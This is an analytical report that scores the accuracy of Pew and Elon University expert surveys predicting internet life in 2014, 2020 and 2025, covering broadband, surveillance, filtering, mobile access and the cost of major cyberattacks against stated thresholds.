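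The 57% who expected most students to be in virtual classes had evidence against it from their own experience. Fox and colleagues also asked respondents what had surprised them about the previous ten years, and one unpleasant surprise was how little schools had changed, although many people had expected them to embrace the internet quickly. Gary Bachula, a technology executive who had worked at the university networking consortium Internet2, wrote that schools and colleges were "enormously resistant" to this kind of change, and he was right about the schools.

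On home entertainment, the best written answers were more accurate than the vote. James Brancheau, a media analyst at the research firm Gartner, wrote that television would lose time to computers but remain central to mainstream households, with the tipping point perhaps closer to 2020. An anonymous respondent wrote, "Functionality will be there, but full adoption will not." On creativity, the written answers were less accurate than the 54% vote. According to Pew Research Center, respondents who wrote about that statement almost universally derided the idea that independent works would command widespread attention, but by 2014 amateur video was doing so.

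The statement on copying cannot be judged right or wrong because it was about what people could do, and the available evidence is about what they did. To check it for 2014, a researcher would have had to ask a sample of users to copy a file. Eszter Hargittai, who studied online skills at Northwestern University, objected that the statement was "not even true in 2004", since the average user would find anonymous networks harder to use than academics and journalists assumed. Michael Wollowski, a computer scientist, suggested that by 2014 "freely" might no longer imply "illegally". That describes Spotify's free, advertising-funded service better than the statement does.

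The predictions about civic involvement and health care are easier to judge, though the measures for both are imperfect. The civic prediction was that groups "of all kinds", including professional and religious ones, would grow. Union membership fell as a share of workers, and church membership fell as a share of adults. Voter turnout also fell, but this is indirect evidence because the prediction listed memberships rather than voting. In health care, more Americans gained insurance in 2014 because the main provisions of the Affordable Care Act took effect. Ted Eytan, a medical director at a health cooperative, had written in 2004 that real reform, including changes to how care is financed, had to come first and that online access would then help to cut costs.

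### Surveillance and arrests

The surveillance statement made two claims. The first was that computing devices in clothes, appliances, cars and phones would allow greater surveillance by governments and businesses. This proved correct. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting. Businesses were at least as eager to collect data, through phones and, as POTs and PANs noted, smart televisions and cars.

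The second claim, that this surveillance would lead to "increasing numbers of arrests" by 2014, has no usable measure. Police forces record what they arrest people for, but seldom whether the arrest began with data from a phone or a car. The US federal courts publish an annual count of arrests that follow court-ordered wiretaps, but it leaves out arrests based on location records, cameras and secret programmes. The claim also covered authoritarian regimes, whose figures are unreliable. Total arrests in the United States fell over the decade, but arrests based on digital surveillance may still have risen.

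Susan Crawford, a law professor, expected private firms to do most of the surveillance, use it for marketing and keep their databases away from the government. The marketing part proved right. The Snowden documents weakened the rest by showing that technology companies handed over data under legal orders. Her forecast is easier to score than the statement she was answering because it named who would hold the data and what they would do with it.

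### Larger networks and more trust

Many of the 27% of respondents who challenged the statement about social networks doubted only its claim about trust. One wrote that networks would grow but trust would not, because the internet would "also bring spam, phishing, worms, and rumor mongering". A scorer would mark both predictions correct.

Whether networks grew "far beyond what has traditionally been the case" depends on who counts as part of a network. Facebook had more than a billion users by 2014, and many could reach several hundred acquaintances with one message. There is much less reason to think that the number of close friends people have rose. Noshir Contractor, a communications researcher, made this distinction in 2004 when he predicted growth in "latent" networks, the contacts that a person could call on but mostly does not. If latent contacts count, the first half of the statement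 is true.

According to the second half of the statement, trust would grow because people would have more sources for checking information about jobs, services and products. Online reviews and seller ratings did work roughly this way. But one respondent had warned that trust in an eBay seller would not necessarily extend to other areas, and Ben Compaine, a consultant at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought more sources could lead to confusion as easily as to trust. In long-running American surveys, the share of people who think most others can be trusted did not rise over the decade. The statement is therefore partly true, but the 47% who disagreed with or challenged it were right to reject it as a whole.

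### Filtering out opposing views

Only 32% of respondents agreed that most people would use the internet to filter out information that challenged their political views, making consensus difficult or impossible. Half disagreed with or challenged the prediction. They had some evidence, because a Pew study from October 2004 had found that internet users were not shutting themselves in echo chambers.

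By 2014 many people believed that the minority had been right. POTs and PANs said studies now showed that such filtering was a major consequence of social networking, but the post named none of them. Researchers remain divided. People tend to follow and share political material from their own side, but records of the news sites they visit generally show mixed reading habits, with only a small group reading almost entirely partisan sources. Both findings can be accurate because people's posts don't reflect everything they read.

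The prediction's wording is also ambiguous in a way that better data would not resolve. In 2004 people filtered the news by choosing which sites to visit. Ten years later Facebook's software ranked posts for its users, most of whom had not asked it to hide anything, and a scorer must decide whether that counts as people using the internet "in a way that filters". American politics did become more polarised, but it is hard to show that the internet caused this. Older Americans grew more polarised too, and only 57% of people aged 65 and over were online in 2014, according to Pew's series. Jorge Reina Schement of Penn State University had expected this kind of outcome, since he thought polarisation came from a clash of values and the internet would merely abet it.

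### How often the majority was right

The fairest count uses the six statements that were clearly false. At least half of the respondents had accepted three of them, on the attack, virtual classes and broadband. Counting the group as right about the other three is generous, because it clearly rejected only the one on online voting. Respondents were tied on civic involvement, with 42% agreeing and 42% disagreeing or challenging the statement, and nearly tied on health care, at 39% to 41%.

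The respondents did worse under a looser rule, which ignores challenges and skipped questions and counts the group's answer as "yes" whenever more people agreed than disagreed. Under this rule, the group said yes to 12 of the 14 statements and was right about only one of the six, online voting. The table compares both rules with two baselines. Its last column adds the four partly true statements, which earn half a point whichever way the group voted.

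| Way of answering | Six false statements | Ten statements with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" if at least half of all respondents agreed | 3 right | 5 points |
| "Yes" if more agreed than disagreed | 1 right | 3 points |
| "No" to everything | 6 right | 8 points |
| The trend of 2000–2004 continues | 6 right | 8 points |

If the attack prediction were judged true, the majority would be right on four of the six statements, and answering "no" every time would be right on five. The share of respondents who agreed also differed little between the false statements, where it averaged 48%, and the partly true ones, where it averaged 51%. With so few statements, neither comparison can prove much about the respondents' skill, but neither gives a reason to rely on their votes.

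Answering "no" to everything worked well partly because the organisers had bundled several claims into one statement. They also drew on old ideas, so respondents were often voting on the conventional hopes and fears of a decade earlier. Elon University notes that in at least five cases, including network attacks, copying and civic involvement, predictions from 1990 to 1995 on the same subject mostly agreed. However, a reader in 2004 who saw only "no" answers would have missed useful information about the growth of surveillance.

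Extending the earlier trend is a more useful comparison because it also predicts the amount of growth. In Pew's series, home broadband rose from 1% of adults in March 2000 to 25% at the end of November 2004, or about five points a year. A straight line from there reaches 76% in late 2014, close to the Census Bureau's 75.1% of households and above Pew's own readings of 67% to 70%. But the result depends heavily on the period chosen. Over the final year alone, the share grew from 19% to 25% or 26%, depending on which November survey is used. Continuing at that pace for ten years gives between 87% and 100%, so someone who looked only at the latest growth would have found the 90% prediction reasonable.

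Someone who expected more of the same would have rejected the other false statements without doing any arithmetic. In 2004, health costs were rising, almost nobody voted online, and few schools had moved any teaching online. The political scientist Robert Putnam had already documented Americans' retreat from community groups.

### Which institutions would change most

Respondents also rated how much the internet would change 11 institutions over the next decade, from 1 for no change to 10 for radical change. News organisations and publishing came top with an average of 8.46, and a third of respondents gave them a 10. Education followed (7.98), then workplaces (7.84), medicine (7.63), politics and government (7.39) and the arts (7.18). International relations (6.74), the military (6.53), families (6.24) and neighbourhoods (6.16) came next, and religion was last (4.69).

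Change in newspapers and change in churches can't be measured on the same scale, so only the rough order of the ranking can be checked. The top and bottom held up well, as American newspapers lost more than half of their advertising revenue between 2004 and 2014, while most worship still took place in person. Ranking education second looks wrong, at least for schools, because most children in 2014 still sat in a room with a teacher. Sixth place looks too low for the arts, because streaming had begun to replace record shops and downloads.

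Jordi Barrat i Esteve, an electronic voting researcher in Spain, explained the order by arguing that institutions built on exchanging information would change most and that religion, a personal matter, would change least. His reasoning was right about news, the arts and religion, but he also expected big changes in education. Schools supervise children as well as informing them, and another respondent had pointed out that younger pupils "still need a watchful eye". One respondent made a more basic objection, denying that the internet "brings" change at all, because each sector shapes how it uses the technology. On that view, a rating of 8 for education was partly a guess about what school boards and teachers would choose.

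### A second grader

The POTs and PANs post is a rare case of someone else grading these predictions. Its author found that the experts had got many predictions wrong and "a few things right", naming only surveillance as a success. The post's verdicts match this report's on the attack, broadband and online voting. They nearly match on virtual classes, where the author gave some credit for advanced degrees. They differ on the other five, mostly because of how the post paraphrased the predictions.

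| Subject | What POTs and PANs graded | Blog's verdict | Verdict above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | A widespread expansion of home-schooling and telecommuting | Did not happen | Cannot be decided |
| Copying | Free peer-to-peer music sharing | Did not happen | Cannot be decided |
| Surveillance | A significant increase in surveillance | Happened | Partly true |
| Social networks | Social networks would be widespread | Happened, and most experts missed it | Partly true |
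| Filtering | People would filter out views they disagree with | Happened, and most experts missed it | Cannot be decided |

The paraphrases are easier to grade than the original predictions because they leave out the part that is hard to judge. The surveillance prediction is a clear success once the claim about arrests is removed. The entry on social networks changes the question. In 2004 the organisers meant a person's circle of contacts, and respondents were doubting a claim about trust, but the blog's author took the 39% as a failure to foresee Facebook and Twitter. The author also judged that telecommuting had grown much less than the experts predicted, although the original statement on families gave no amount.

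Two graders can also agree while using different numbers, as they did on broadband. The blog cites Leichtman's figure of 83% of homes at the end of 2013, while Lightwave reports 79% from the same firm for 2014 and says that 84% of homes had internet service of any kind. The prediction of 90% was wrong by either broadband figure, but the graders would have disagreed if the threshold had been 80%.

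The blog also blames the experts for missing the importance of smartphones. None of the 14 statements was about whether phones would become a main way of going online, so the votes cannot show what respondents thought about it. Some respondents expected this in their written answers, but that counts only as coverage. Bill Eager, an internet marketer, expected "a new generation of small, portable, wireless access tools", and an anonymous respondent wrote that the main uses of the internet were already moving to portable devices.

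The organisers did not publish votes by person, and the blog's author regretted that nobody could see who had predicted best. The signed answers allow a partial check. Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* advertises "over a thousand prescient statements", but the people who wrote on several subjects have mixed records. Bachula, who was right about schools, also expected television and computers to converge in less than ten years. Metcalfe expected the problem of illegal copying to be solved because private property was too valuable, and legal streaming did partly solve it. He also expected video blogs to replace television channels.

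## The 2005–2011 predictions for 2020

Pew and Elon ran four more rounds between late 2005 and 2011, all asking about life in 2020. As that year ended, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) reviewed nine of the 33 scenarios in *Predicting the Internet*. None of the nine had fully come true and four were false, so their conclusion that many forecasts were "on the mark" was too generous. Another 15 scenarios from the same rounds did about as well. Respondents leaned against five of these 24 scenarios, none of which can be shown to have come true, and towards the other 19, of which two fully came true.

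| Round | People who answered | Scenarios | Form of the question | Scenarios in the 2020 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 742 | 7 | Agree or disagree | 3 |
| 2007–08 | 1,196 (578 experts) | 8 | Agree or disagree | 3 |
| 2009–10 | 895 (371 experts) | 10 | Choose between two opposites | 2 |
| 2011 | 1,021 | 8 | Choose between two opposites | 1 |

From 2009–10 the organisers used "tension pairs", two opposite accounts of 2020, and asked people to pick the more likely one. Few people skipped a pair in that round, while up to 16% of the experts had skipped a scenario two years earlier. But both accounts in a pair can turn out false, and many respondents expected some of each. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Smart Systems* quotes an anonymous respondent who was given two opposite futures for the home and proposed a third, made by joining both texts end to end.

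### The nine scenarios in the review

The review is also available as a web page, Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020). It has no grading scale, so the table gives the closest thing to a verdict in its text. The last column applies the rules used for the 2014 predictions, under which a scenario is true only if all its main claims held. The votes come from the original reports, including Anderson and Rainie's *The Future of the Internet II* (2006) and Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008).

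| Scenario for 2020 | Agreed–disagreed | Conclusion in the review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet "has enhanced human intelligence", and people "make better choices" | 81%–16% | "progressed since then in a complex way" | Cannot be decided |
| "Social tolerance has advanced significantly due in great part to the Internet" | 32%–56% | The doubters were broadly right | False |
| Western firms that help regimes to block protesters face "significant penalties in other markets" | 51%–39% | Neither this nor its opposite happened | False |
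| "English will be so indispensable in communicating that it displaces some languages" | 42%–57% | The doubters were "somewhat accurate, but with large caveats" | False |
| Virtual reality makes most people in tech-savvy communities more productive, but brings "serious addiction problems for many" | 56%–39% | "not quite come to fruition" | False |
| Most well-equipped users spend part of the day linked to augmented or alternate worlds | 55%–30% | Has not happened yet | Partly true |
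| Knowledge workers "have willingly eliminated" the line between work and personal time, "a net-positive for people" | 56%–29% | "indisputably true" | Partly true |
| Mobile communications are "available to anyone anywhere on the globe at an extremely low cost" | 56%–43% | Wide coverage, uneven prices | Partly true |
| Online cooperation makes institutions "significantly more efficient and responsive" | 72%–26% | Mixed | Cannot be decided |

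The verdict on work and leisure is the easiest to fault. Elon University calls the scenario "indisputably true" because COVID-19 drove many Americans to work entirely from home, and because phones and email had already carried work into private life. The boundary did blur, but people who worked from home because their office had closed had not "willingly" given it up, so the pandemic counts against that claim. The scenario's title ended with "and that's OK", but the review includes no measure of whether workers were better off. French legislators were worried enough about after-hours email to give employees a legal right to disconnect from 2017. The organisers concede that nobody was meeting in virtual-reality rooms but maintain that the prediction's "overall sentiment" held. However, the idea that people would choose this way of living and benefit from it is the part of the prediction with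 the least support.

The review was too strict about augmented reality. It based its verdict on how few people used the technology regularly, apart from fans of the game Pokémon Go, Google Maps' camera directions or Snapchat's filters. But the scenario also covered virtual worlds and "mirror worlds", meaning digital copies of real places. It required organisations to have a presence in the metaverse "and/or" the geoWeb, which is online information tied to locations. By 2020 hundreds of millions of people had played in online worlds such as Minecraft and Fortnite, and any shop with an entry on Google Maps was on the geoWeb. The predicted "seamless transitions" between artificial and real life did not happen. Susan Mernit, a former Yahoo executive, had doubted they would in 2007–08, when she expected virtual worlds to appeal to "the geeks and the gamers".

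The 2005–06 scenario on virtual reality was bolder and did worse, since hardly anyone did their job in virtual reality in 2020. The review mentions that some people developed unhealthy obsessions with ordinary computer games, but the scenario was about virtual reality. The organisers had already softened this prediction when they announced the results. Elon University's news release, *The Future of the Internet II* (2006), reported that 56% expected "some addiction problems", although the scenario respondents voted on predicted serious problems for many.

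The prediction about mobile access is the hardest to score. Elon University cites International Telecommunication Union figures showing that about 93% of the world's people had 3G coverage or better in 2020, and 85% had 4G. Yet 3.6 billion people did not use the internet in 2019. A gigabyte of mobile data cost $75.20 on average in Zimbabwe and 88 cents in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The scenario also included perfected interoperability and smooth data flow, but campaigners counted 213 deliberate internet shutdowns in 33 countries in 2019. Under strict scoring, the whole scenario would be false, because 93% is not "anyone anywhere". Partial credit seems fairer because coverage was so close to universal.

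Most respondents rejected the English scenario, and they were right to. It claimed that networks would have merged the world into one space where people everywhere could meet face to face online, which was impossible while nearly half of humanity was offline. Nobody has shown that English displaced other languages either. But the figures in the review don't show English losing ground. About 45% of online content was in English in 2005, and English was the language of 61% of websites in December 2020. These figures measure different things, so they don't prove that English gained ground either. David Clark, an internet pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a better argument, that most people would use the internet in their own language. In 2020 he said that it is easier for 1,000 entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn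 English.

The tolerance scenario is unusual because it includes tests of its accuracy, which are lower levels of violence, less sectarian strife and fewer hate crimes. The review doesn't apply these tests. It cites a count of more than 1,000 American hate groups in early 2019, without an earlier figure for comparison, and raises concerns about filter bubbles. As for the tests themselves, sectarian wars in Syria, Iraq and Yemen had killed hundreds of thousands of people, and American police forces reported about as many hate crimes in 2019 as in 2007. American violent crime had fallen, but that decline began before most Americans were online. Christine Boese, a digital strategist who had rejected the scenario, pointed out that acceptance of gay marriage had spread very quickly. The verdict is therefore "false" for the world as a whole, with real exceptions.

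The vote on technology firms partly reflected hopes rather than predictions. The 51% chose a future in which a Western telecommunications company could not help an authoritarian government monitor protesters without being punished elsewhere. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of Corporate Responsibility*, many of them wrote that this was more their hope than their prediction, and a significant number expected the opposite scenario. Ross Rader of the internet company Hover argued that for every firm that stood up to a dictator, another would do what the dictator asked. The review's conclusion that neither scenario had happened was fair.

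The two scenarios with the largest majorities can't be graded. Intelligence has no agreed definition, and the review cites a 2019 overview of research that partly supports both Nicholas Carr, the writer whose article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" prompted the question, and Jamais Cascio, the futurist who wrote a rebuttal. Both statements in the pair about institutions could be true, since a tax office can answer people faster online and still run itself as it did in 1990. Some respondents who picked the optimistic statement doubted its timing. *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) quotes Matthew Allen, an internet researcher in Australia, who wrote that "the date is the main problem".

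### Wrong dates and mismatched figures

The review's summary misdates two questions, so it is worth checking the review against the original reports. The summary places the question about English in the 2011 round and the question about institutions in 2005–06. The detailed section correctly dates the English question to 2005–06 and the institutions question to 2009–10. The English question appears in Anderson and Rainie's 2006 table, and Pew and Elon collected the answers about institutions between 2 December 2009 and 11 January 2010. Respondents were therefore looking about 15 years ahead on English and ten on institutions, rather than the nine and 15 implied by the summary.

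The review also gives the wrong figure for the vote on technology firms, listing 34% for the pessimistic scenario. Pew Research Center published 39%, so the optimists led by 12 points, not 17.

The review's percentages also describe different groups. It reports that 81% thought the internet would raise intelligence, but that is 81% of the 371 regular experts. Anderson and Rainie reported in February 2010 that the figure among all 895 respondents was 76%. For institutions, the review gives the figure for all respondents, 72%, while the experts' figure was 71%. The gaps are small, but a reader comparing the two questions would not know that the groups differ.

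The Elon University release on the 2007–08 round contains an older error. It reports that 16% of the 578 experts, about 92 people, skipped the scenario on internet architecture. But for all 1,196 respondents, including those experts, it prints an asterisk, which usually means less than half a percent, or fewer than six people. The two figures can't both be right. The figures for all respondents on this question are identical to those for the mobile phone scenario, so someone probably copied them from the wrong row.

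### Who chose the scenarios and who graded them

Vogels and colleagues don't explain why they picked these eight topics or state what would count as success, so the standard can vary from one verdict to the next. They judged the work scenario "indisputably true" for one of its three main claims but gave the augmented-reality scenario no credit for the claims that held. The review's individual conclusions don't support its headline. They call one scenario true, treat the doubters as right or roughly right on tolerance and English, and describe the other six as failed, mixed or unresolved.

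Janna Quitney Anderson and Lee Rainie were also reviewing their own work, since they had run the whole series, and their co-author, Emily Vogels, worked at Pew. All three had an interest in showing that the canvassings were worth reading, though they printed long interviews in which respondents admitted mistakes. Outside graders, such as the contractors who scored science-fiction writers' predictions for Arb Research, would have had less reason to be lenient.

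The choice of interviewees probably helped the series too. Boese, Clark, Mernit and the consultant Stowe Boyd had all doubted or qualified a scenario that later failed in whole or in part. According to the review, Louis Nauges, a French internet strategist, had anticipated the move to mobile connectivity well. He did predict that mobile internet would dominate, but he also predicted that by 2020 most mobile networks would provide at least one gigabit per second, "anywhere, anytime", and that devices would carry "zero applications". Typical speeds in 2020 were a small fraction of that, and phones carried many apps. Nauges nevertheless described his predictions as "reasonably accurate".

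The interviewers asked seven of their nine interviewees how confident they had been in their predictions. Boese said "very confident" and Clark "pretty confident", but they were recalling this in 2020, so hindsight bias may have affected their answers, and nobody had recorded a probability at the time. 'Gbenga Sesan, who leads a digital rights organisation in Nigeria, said he had been speaking "from a place of hope" when he predicted that work and leisure would blend.

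### Fifteen scenarios that the review left out

If the organisers had picked flattering examples, the 24 scenarios they left out should have done worse. The next table grades 15 of them, using the experts' votes for 2007–08 and all respondents' votes for 2009–10. The outcomes rest mostly on general knowledge of the period, so they are less certain than the mobile coverage figures above.

| Round | Scenario for 2020, shortened | Agreed | Position in 2020 | Verdict |
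|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Technology slips out of human control, and nobody notices until it is too late | 42% | An unnoticed danger leaves nothing to check | Cannot be decided |
| 2005–06 | Greater transparency makes the world better, despite lost privacy | 46% | No agreed way to weigh gains against losses | Cannot be decided |
| 2005–06 | National boundaries blur completely, and other groupings replace them | 52% | States remained, and most closed their borders in the pandemic | False |
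| 2005–06 | People who refuse technology form a separate culture, and some turn violent | 58% | Arsonists attacked phone masts in Britain; no separate culture formed | Partly true |
| 2007–08 | The phone is the main internet connection, and the only one for most people | 77% | Phones became the main connection, but many users had other devices | Partly true |
| 2007–08 | Strict copyright controls bill users automatically and report offenders | 31% | Unlicensed copying continued, without automatic reports to the authorities | False |
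| 2007–08 | People share more about themselves and become more forgiving | 45% | Sharing grew, but old posts still cost people their jobs | Partly true |
| 2007–08 | Talking to devices, touch interfaces and typing in the air are common | 64% | Touchscreens and voice assistants were common; typing in the air was not | Partly true |
| 2007–08 | Engineers refine the original internet architecture and do not replace it | 78% | The same basic design remained in use, and so did online crime | True |
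| 2009–10 | The internet has clearly improved reading and writing | 65% | No agreed measure | Cannot be decided |
| 2009–10 | Popular new gadgets often come "out of the blue" | 80% | No test of surprise | Cannot be decided |
| 2009–10 | Most disputes over information flows end with few restrictions | 61% | Shutdowns spread, and American regulators repealed net-neutrality rules | False |
| 2009–10 | People can still communicate anonymously online | 55% | Still possible, though tracking had grown | True |
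| 2011 | Paying by phone nearly eliminates cash and credit cards | 65% | Cash and cards still dominated in advanced countries | False |
| 2011 | The connected home is a model of efficiency | 51% | Smart speakers spread, but most homes used resources much as before | False |

The count omits the other nine scenarios, some of which would be hard to grade whatever happened. *Millennials will benefit and suffer due to their hyperconnected lives* (Anderson and Rainie, 2012) summarises a mixed expectation about young people that almost no outcome could contradict. EdSurge's *Will Games Run The World in 2020?* (2012) describes a "virtual dead heat" on whether game-like rewards would spread through daily life, with 42% on the sceptical side. Campus Technology's *Education Leaders See MOOCs, Distance Learning as the Future of Higher Ed* (2012) covers two scenarios about universities. The pandemic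 put most university teaching online in 2020, so a scorer would have to decide whether an emergency measure counts.

The nine scenarios in the review are fairly typical. The comparison below gives one point for each scenario the larger group of respondents got right and half a point for each scenario that was partly true.

| Way of answering | Seven reviewed scenarios with a verdict | Eleven others with a verdict | All 18 |
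|---|---|---|---|
| Side with the larger group of respondents | 3.5 points | 5 points | 8.5 points |
| "No" to everything | 5.5 points | 7 points | 12.5 points |
| Expect little to change | 5.5 points | 9 points | 14.5 points |

Respondents earned about half the available points on both sets, so the review's choice of topics did not make the series look more accurate. If anything, the organisers left out its best results, which were the two scenarios that came true, on architecture and anonymity, and the successful part of the mobile phone prediction. The favourable headline came from how they described the outcomes. Using the review's own verdicts in the two cases disputed above, with the work scenario as true and the augmented-reality one as false, would not change any of the totals.

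The baseline "expect little to change" did best because both scenarios that came true described continuity. But it is poor at warning of large changes, which is what readers most want from experts, and it would have missed the rise of the phone. Respondents predicted that rise, including 77% of the experts. They were also right to reject strict copyright control. Giulio Prisco, a software executive, wrote in 2008 that "you cannot stop a tide with a spoon".

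Large majorities did not guarantee useful forecasts. Five of the 24 scenarios had the support of more than 70% of respondents, but the ones on intelligence, surprising gadgets and responsive institutions are too vague to grade, which may be one reason they were so easy to accept. Scenarios with small majorities did badly. Of the eight with 51% to 56% in favour, four were false, three were partly true and one was true.

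The written answers were again more accurate than the votes in several cases. On smart homes, 51% chose the scenario in which homes became efficient, but Pew Research Center found that the vast majority of comments criticised it. Charlie Firestone of the Aspen Institute blamed a lack of alignment among utilities, internet providers and manufacturers. Tracy Rolling, who worked on product design at Nokia, wrote that people "like for their homes to be dumb". The organisers based their headline on the comments, contradicting the vote. It appears in Elon University's *The 2012 Survey* (2012), an index of the results, and accurately predicts that advanced homes "will evolve slowly due to systems' complexity, costs".

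Digital wallets show the same gap. The 65% agreed that phone payments would nearly eliminate the need for cash or credit cards by 2020. Yet Pew Research Center's *The Future of Money in a Mobile Age* notes that relatively few of them expected other forms of payment to disappear entirely. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, thought the 2020 date "might be a bit optimistic", and an anonymous respondent suggested 2030. Amber Case, who ran a location-software company, reasoned that cash and cheques had survived the arrival of credit cards, so a new method of payment would simply join the others. Similarly, on the open internet question, many who chose the scenario with few restrictions called their answer a hope, according to Anderson and Rainie.

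The organisers told respondents that some choices might be "impossible to decide", and their 2011 reports state that the surveys were "not meant to imply any type of futures forecast". The second statement is a sensible description of the votes, but it fits poorly with a later announcement that many forecasts were accurate.

### What the respondents had missed

The interviews in the 2020 review are more informative than its verdicts, because several people explained where their thinking had gone wrong.

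Cascio said he had "entirely missed" the internet's impact on emotion. In 2009 and 2010 he and other futurists saw the internet mainly as a source of information, so they asked how it would affect thinking. People turned out to use it mostly to interact with one another, and social media demand attention and reward strong reactions. Whether or not the internet was making people stupid, Cascio said, "it certainly seems to be making us angry". He also regretted assuming that it was always good for marginalised groups to find each other online, since some groups are marginal because they are harmful.

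One respondent, Larry Press of California State University, Dominguez Hills, wrote at the time that changes in emotion and personality would probably be "more marked" than changes in intelligence. The canvassing therefore covered the point, but only in a single sentence among hundreds of comments. The question's wording did not encourage comments about feelings, because both of its paired statements were about intelligence.

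In 2007–08 Boese, who had studied arguments in online communities for her 1998 doctoral dissertation, predicted that the internet would polarise people. It did, to an extent that surprised her. She did not foresee algorithmic feeds, which choose what each user sees and were not yet a powerful social force when she answered. She had also believed that polarisation needed the distance of online life to grow, because manners restrain people who meet in person. By 2020 she saw it in living rooms as well, and she blamed cable news along with the feeds.

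Stephen Downes, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, made the opposite mistake. He had predicted that by 2020 people would be well into replacing industrial-age institutions and would be governing and educating themselves. In 2020 he was surprised "how slowly it has all happened". He said the change would take 20 or 30 years, with another ten to go, and attributed the delay more to inertia than to resistance. The review cites him as having foreseen the change, which is accurate only if his date is ignored.

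Others were surprised by how quickly people adopted new technology. Sesan thought many analysts had underestimated people's appetite for it, and noted that Africa's internet users had grown from 4.5 million in 2000 to more than 526 million. Clark recalled that engineers could stream video in the mid-1980s but had to wait for networks with enough capacity. Once those networks existed, people adopted such services faster than he expected.

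These accounts are consistent if individuals adopt a finished tool quickly while organisations change slowly. The graded scenarios mostly fit this pattern. Predictions about phones and touchscreens, which people can buy for themselves, did well. Digital wallets and efficient homes needed shops, banks, utilities and manufacturers to change together, and respondents who predicted them by 2020 were wrong.

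## Internet predictions for 2025 and 2026

In late 2013 Pew and Elon asked experts about life in 2025 and, unusually for them, included a dollar figure in a question. They sent more than 12,000 invitations. The methods note in Pew Research Center's *Digital Life in 2025* (2014) counts 2,551 people who answered at least one question, but the report's overview gives 2,558. Anderson (2014), in *What will digital life look like in 2025?*, rounds the number up to "nearly 3,000".

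Apart from the question on AI and jobs, the round had five yes-or-no questions. Most respondents were right about privacy and wrong about cyberattacks and obstacles to sharing online. The other two predictions came partly true. The judgment about cyberattacks is based on published damage estimates, and the others mostly on general knowledge of the period.

| Prediction for 2025, shortened | People who answered | Said yes | Position in 2025 | Verdict |
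|---|---|---|---|---|
| A major cyberattack has done widespread harm to a nation's security | 1,642 | 61% | No attack came near the stated threshold and also harmed a nation's security | False |
| The Internet of Things has widespread, beneficial effects on everyday life | 1,606 | 83% | Connected devices were common; no agreed measure of benefit | Partly true |
| A secure, trusted and easy-to-use system of privacy rights exists | 2,511 | 45% | Europe had a strong law, the United States had no general one, and distrust persisted | False |
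| People face significant new obstacles to getting and sharing content | more than 1,400 | 35% | Blocking and shutdowns spread | True |
| Compelling new applications exploit much faster American connections | 1,464 | 86% | New applications appeared, but few needed the extra speed | Partly true |

### A cyberattack costing tens of billions

For Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014), respondents were asked whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would "have caused widespread harm to a nation's security" and its capacity to defend itself and its people. In the question, widespread harm meant significant loss of life, or property losses, damage or theft "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". Sixty-one percent said yes, a smaller majority than the 86% of people taking a side who had agreed with the vaguer 2004 statement.

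The most expensive attack after the vote was NotPetya in June 2017. Russian military intelligence hid destructive software in a Ukrainian accounting program, and the attack spread to 65 countries. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) treats that as the most credible estimate, but recalls once estimating $8 billion in an off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. "Tens of billions" ordinarily means at least $20 billion, so NotPetya's damage was about half that threshold.

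Most of the figures below come from Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent. The figure for the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*.

| Attack | Year | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | 2017 | $10 billion |
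| WannaCry, ransomware that spread worldwide | 2017 | $4 billion |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 2025 | £1.9 billion (about $2.55 billion) |
| Change Healthcare, an American payments processor | 2024 | about $2 billion |
| CDK, a software supplier to car dealers | 2024 | about $2 billion |
| Equifax, a credit bureau | 2017 | $1.4 billion |
| MOVEit, a file-transfer program | 2023 | $1 billion, or more than $9 billion |

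The gap between the two MOVEit figures shows how uncertain such estimates are. The higher one multiplies the number of stolen records by a standard cost per record. Johansmeyer rejects it in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* because it implies that one victim, the reinsurer Wilton Re, lost about $200 million, nearly 80% of its yearly premium income, and the company announced no such loss. The same article gives three different totals for MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage (a faulty update, not an attack): $5.7 billion, $8–10 billion and $810 billion. The last is evidently a misprint, and the separate estimates add up to about $6.7 billion. The prediction still fails, since even the higher MOVEit figure is well below $20 billion.

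The prediction also required harm to "a nation's security", and most of NotPetya's cost fell on companies outside the country it was aimed at. The drug maker Merck alone lost nearly $2 billion. *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* (Johansmeyer, Irregular Warfare Initiative) puts Ukraine's loss at $560 million, or about 0.5% of its gross domestic product. The British Foreign Office spoke of "a new era of warfare" when it blamed Russia (Meyer 2018, *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*), but it was describing Russia's conduct, not measuring the harm.

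Attacks that did damage a nation's security caused far smaller economic losses. In the SolarWinds operation, which came to light in 2020, Russian hackers used network-management software to enter American federal agencies. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article calls the implications for national security "devastating" and puts the economic cost below $200 million. Bob Briscoe, a network researcher at British Telecom, had described this kind of operation in Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase*. He expected major attacks but doubted that they would do widespread harm. He wrote that capable attackers would prefer "stealth attacks to extract information", because open harm would alert the victim and end the attackers' access.

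No single cyberattack is known to have killed many people, so the prediction also fails on loss of life. In 2024 an attack on a London pathology provider delayed blood tests, and the hospital trust involved later named the delay as one factor in a patient's death. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off electricity to 230,000 people for six hours.

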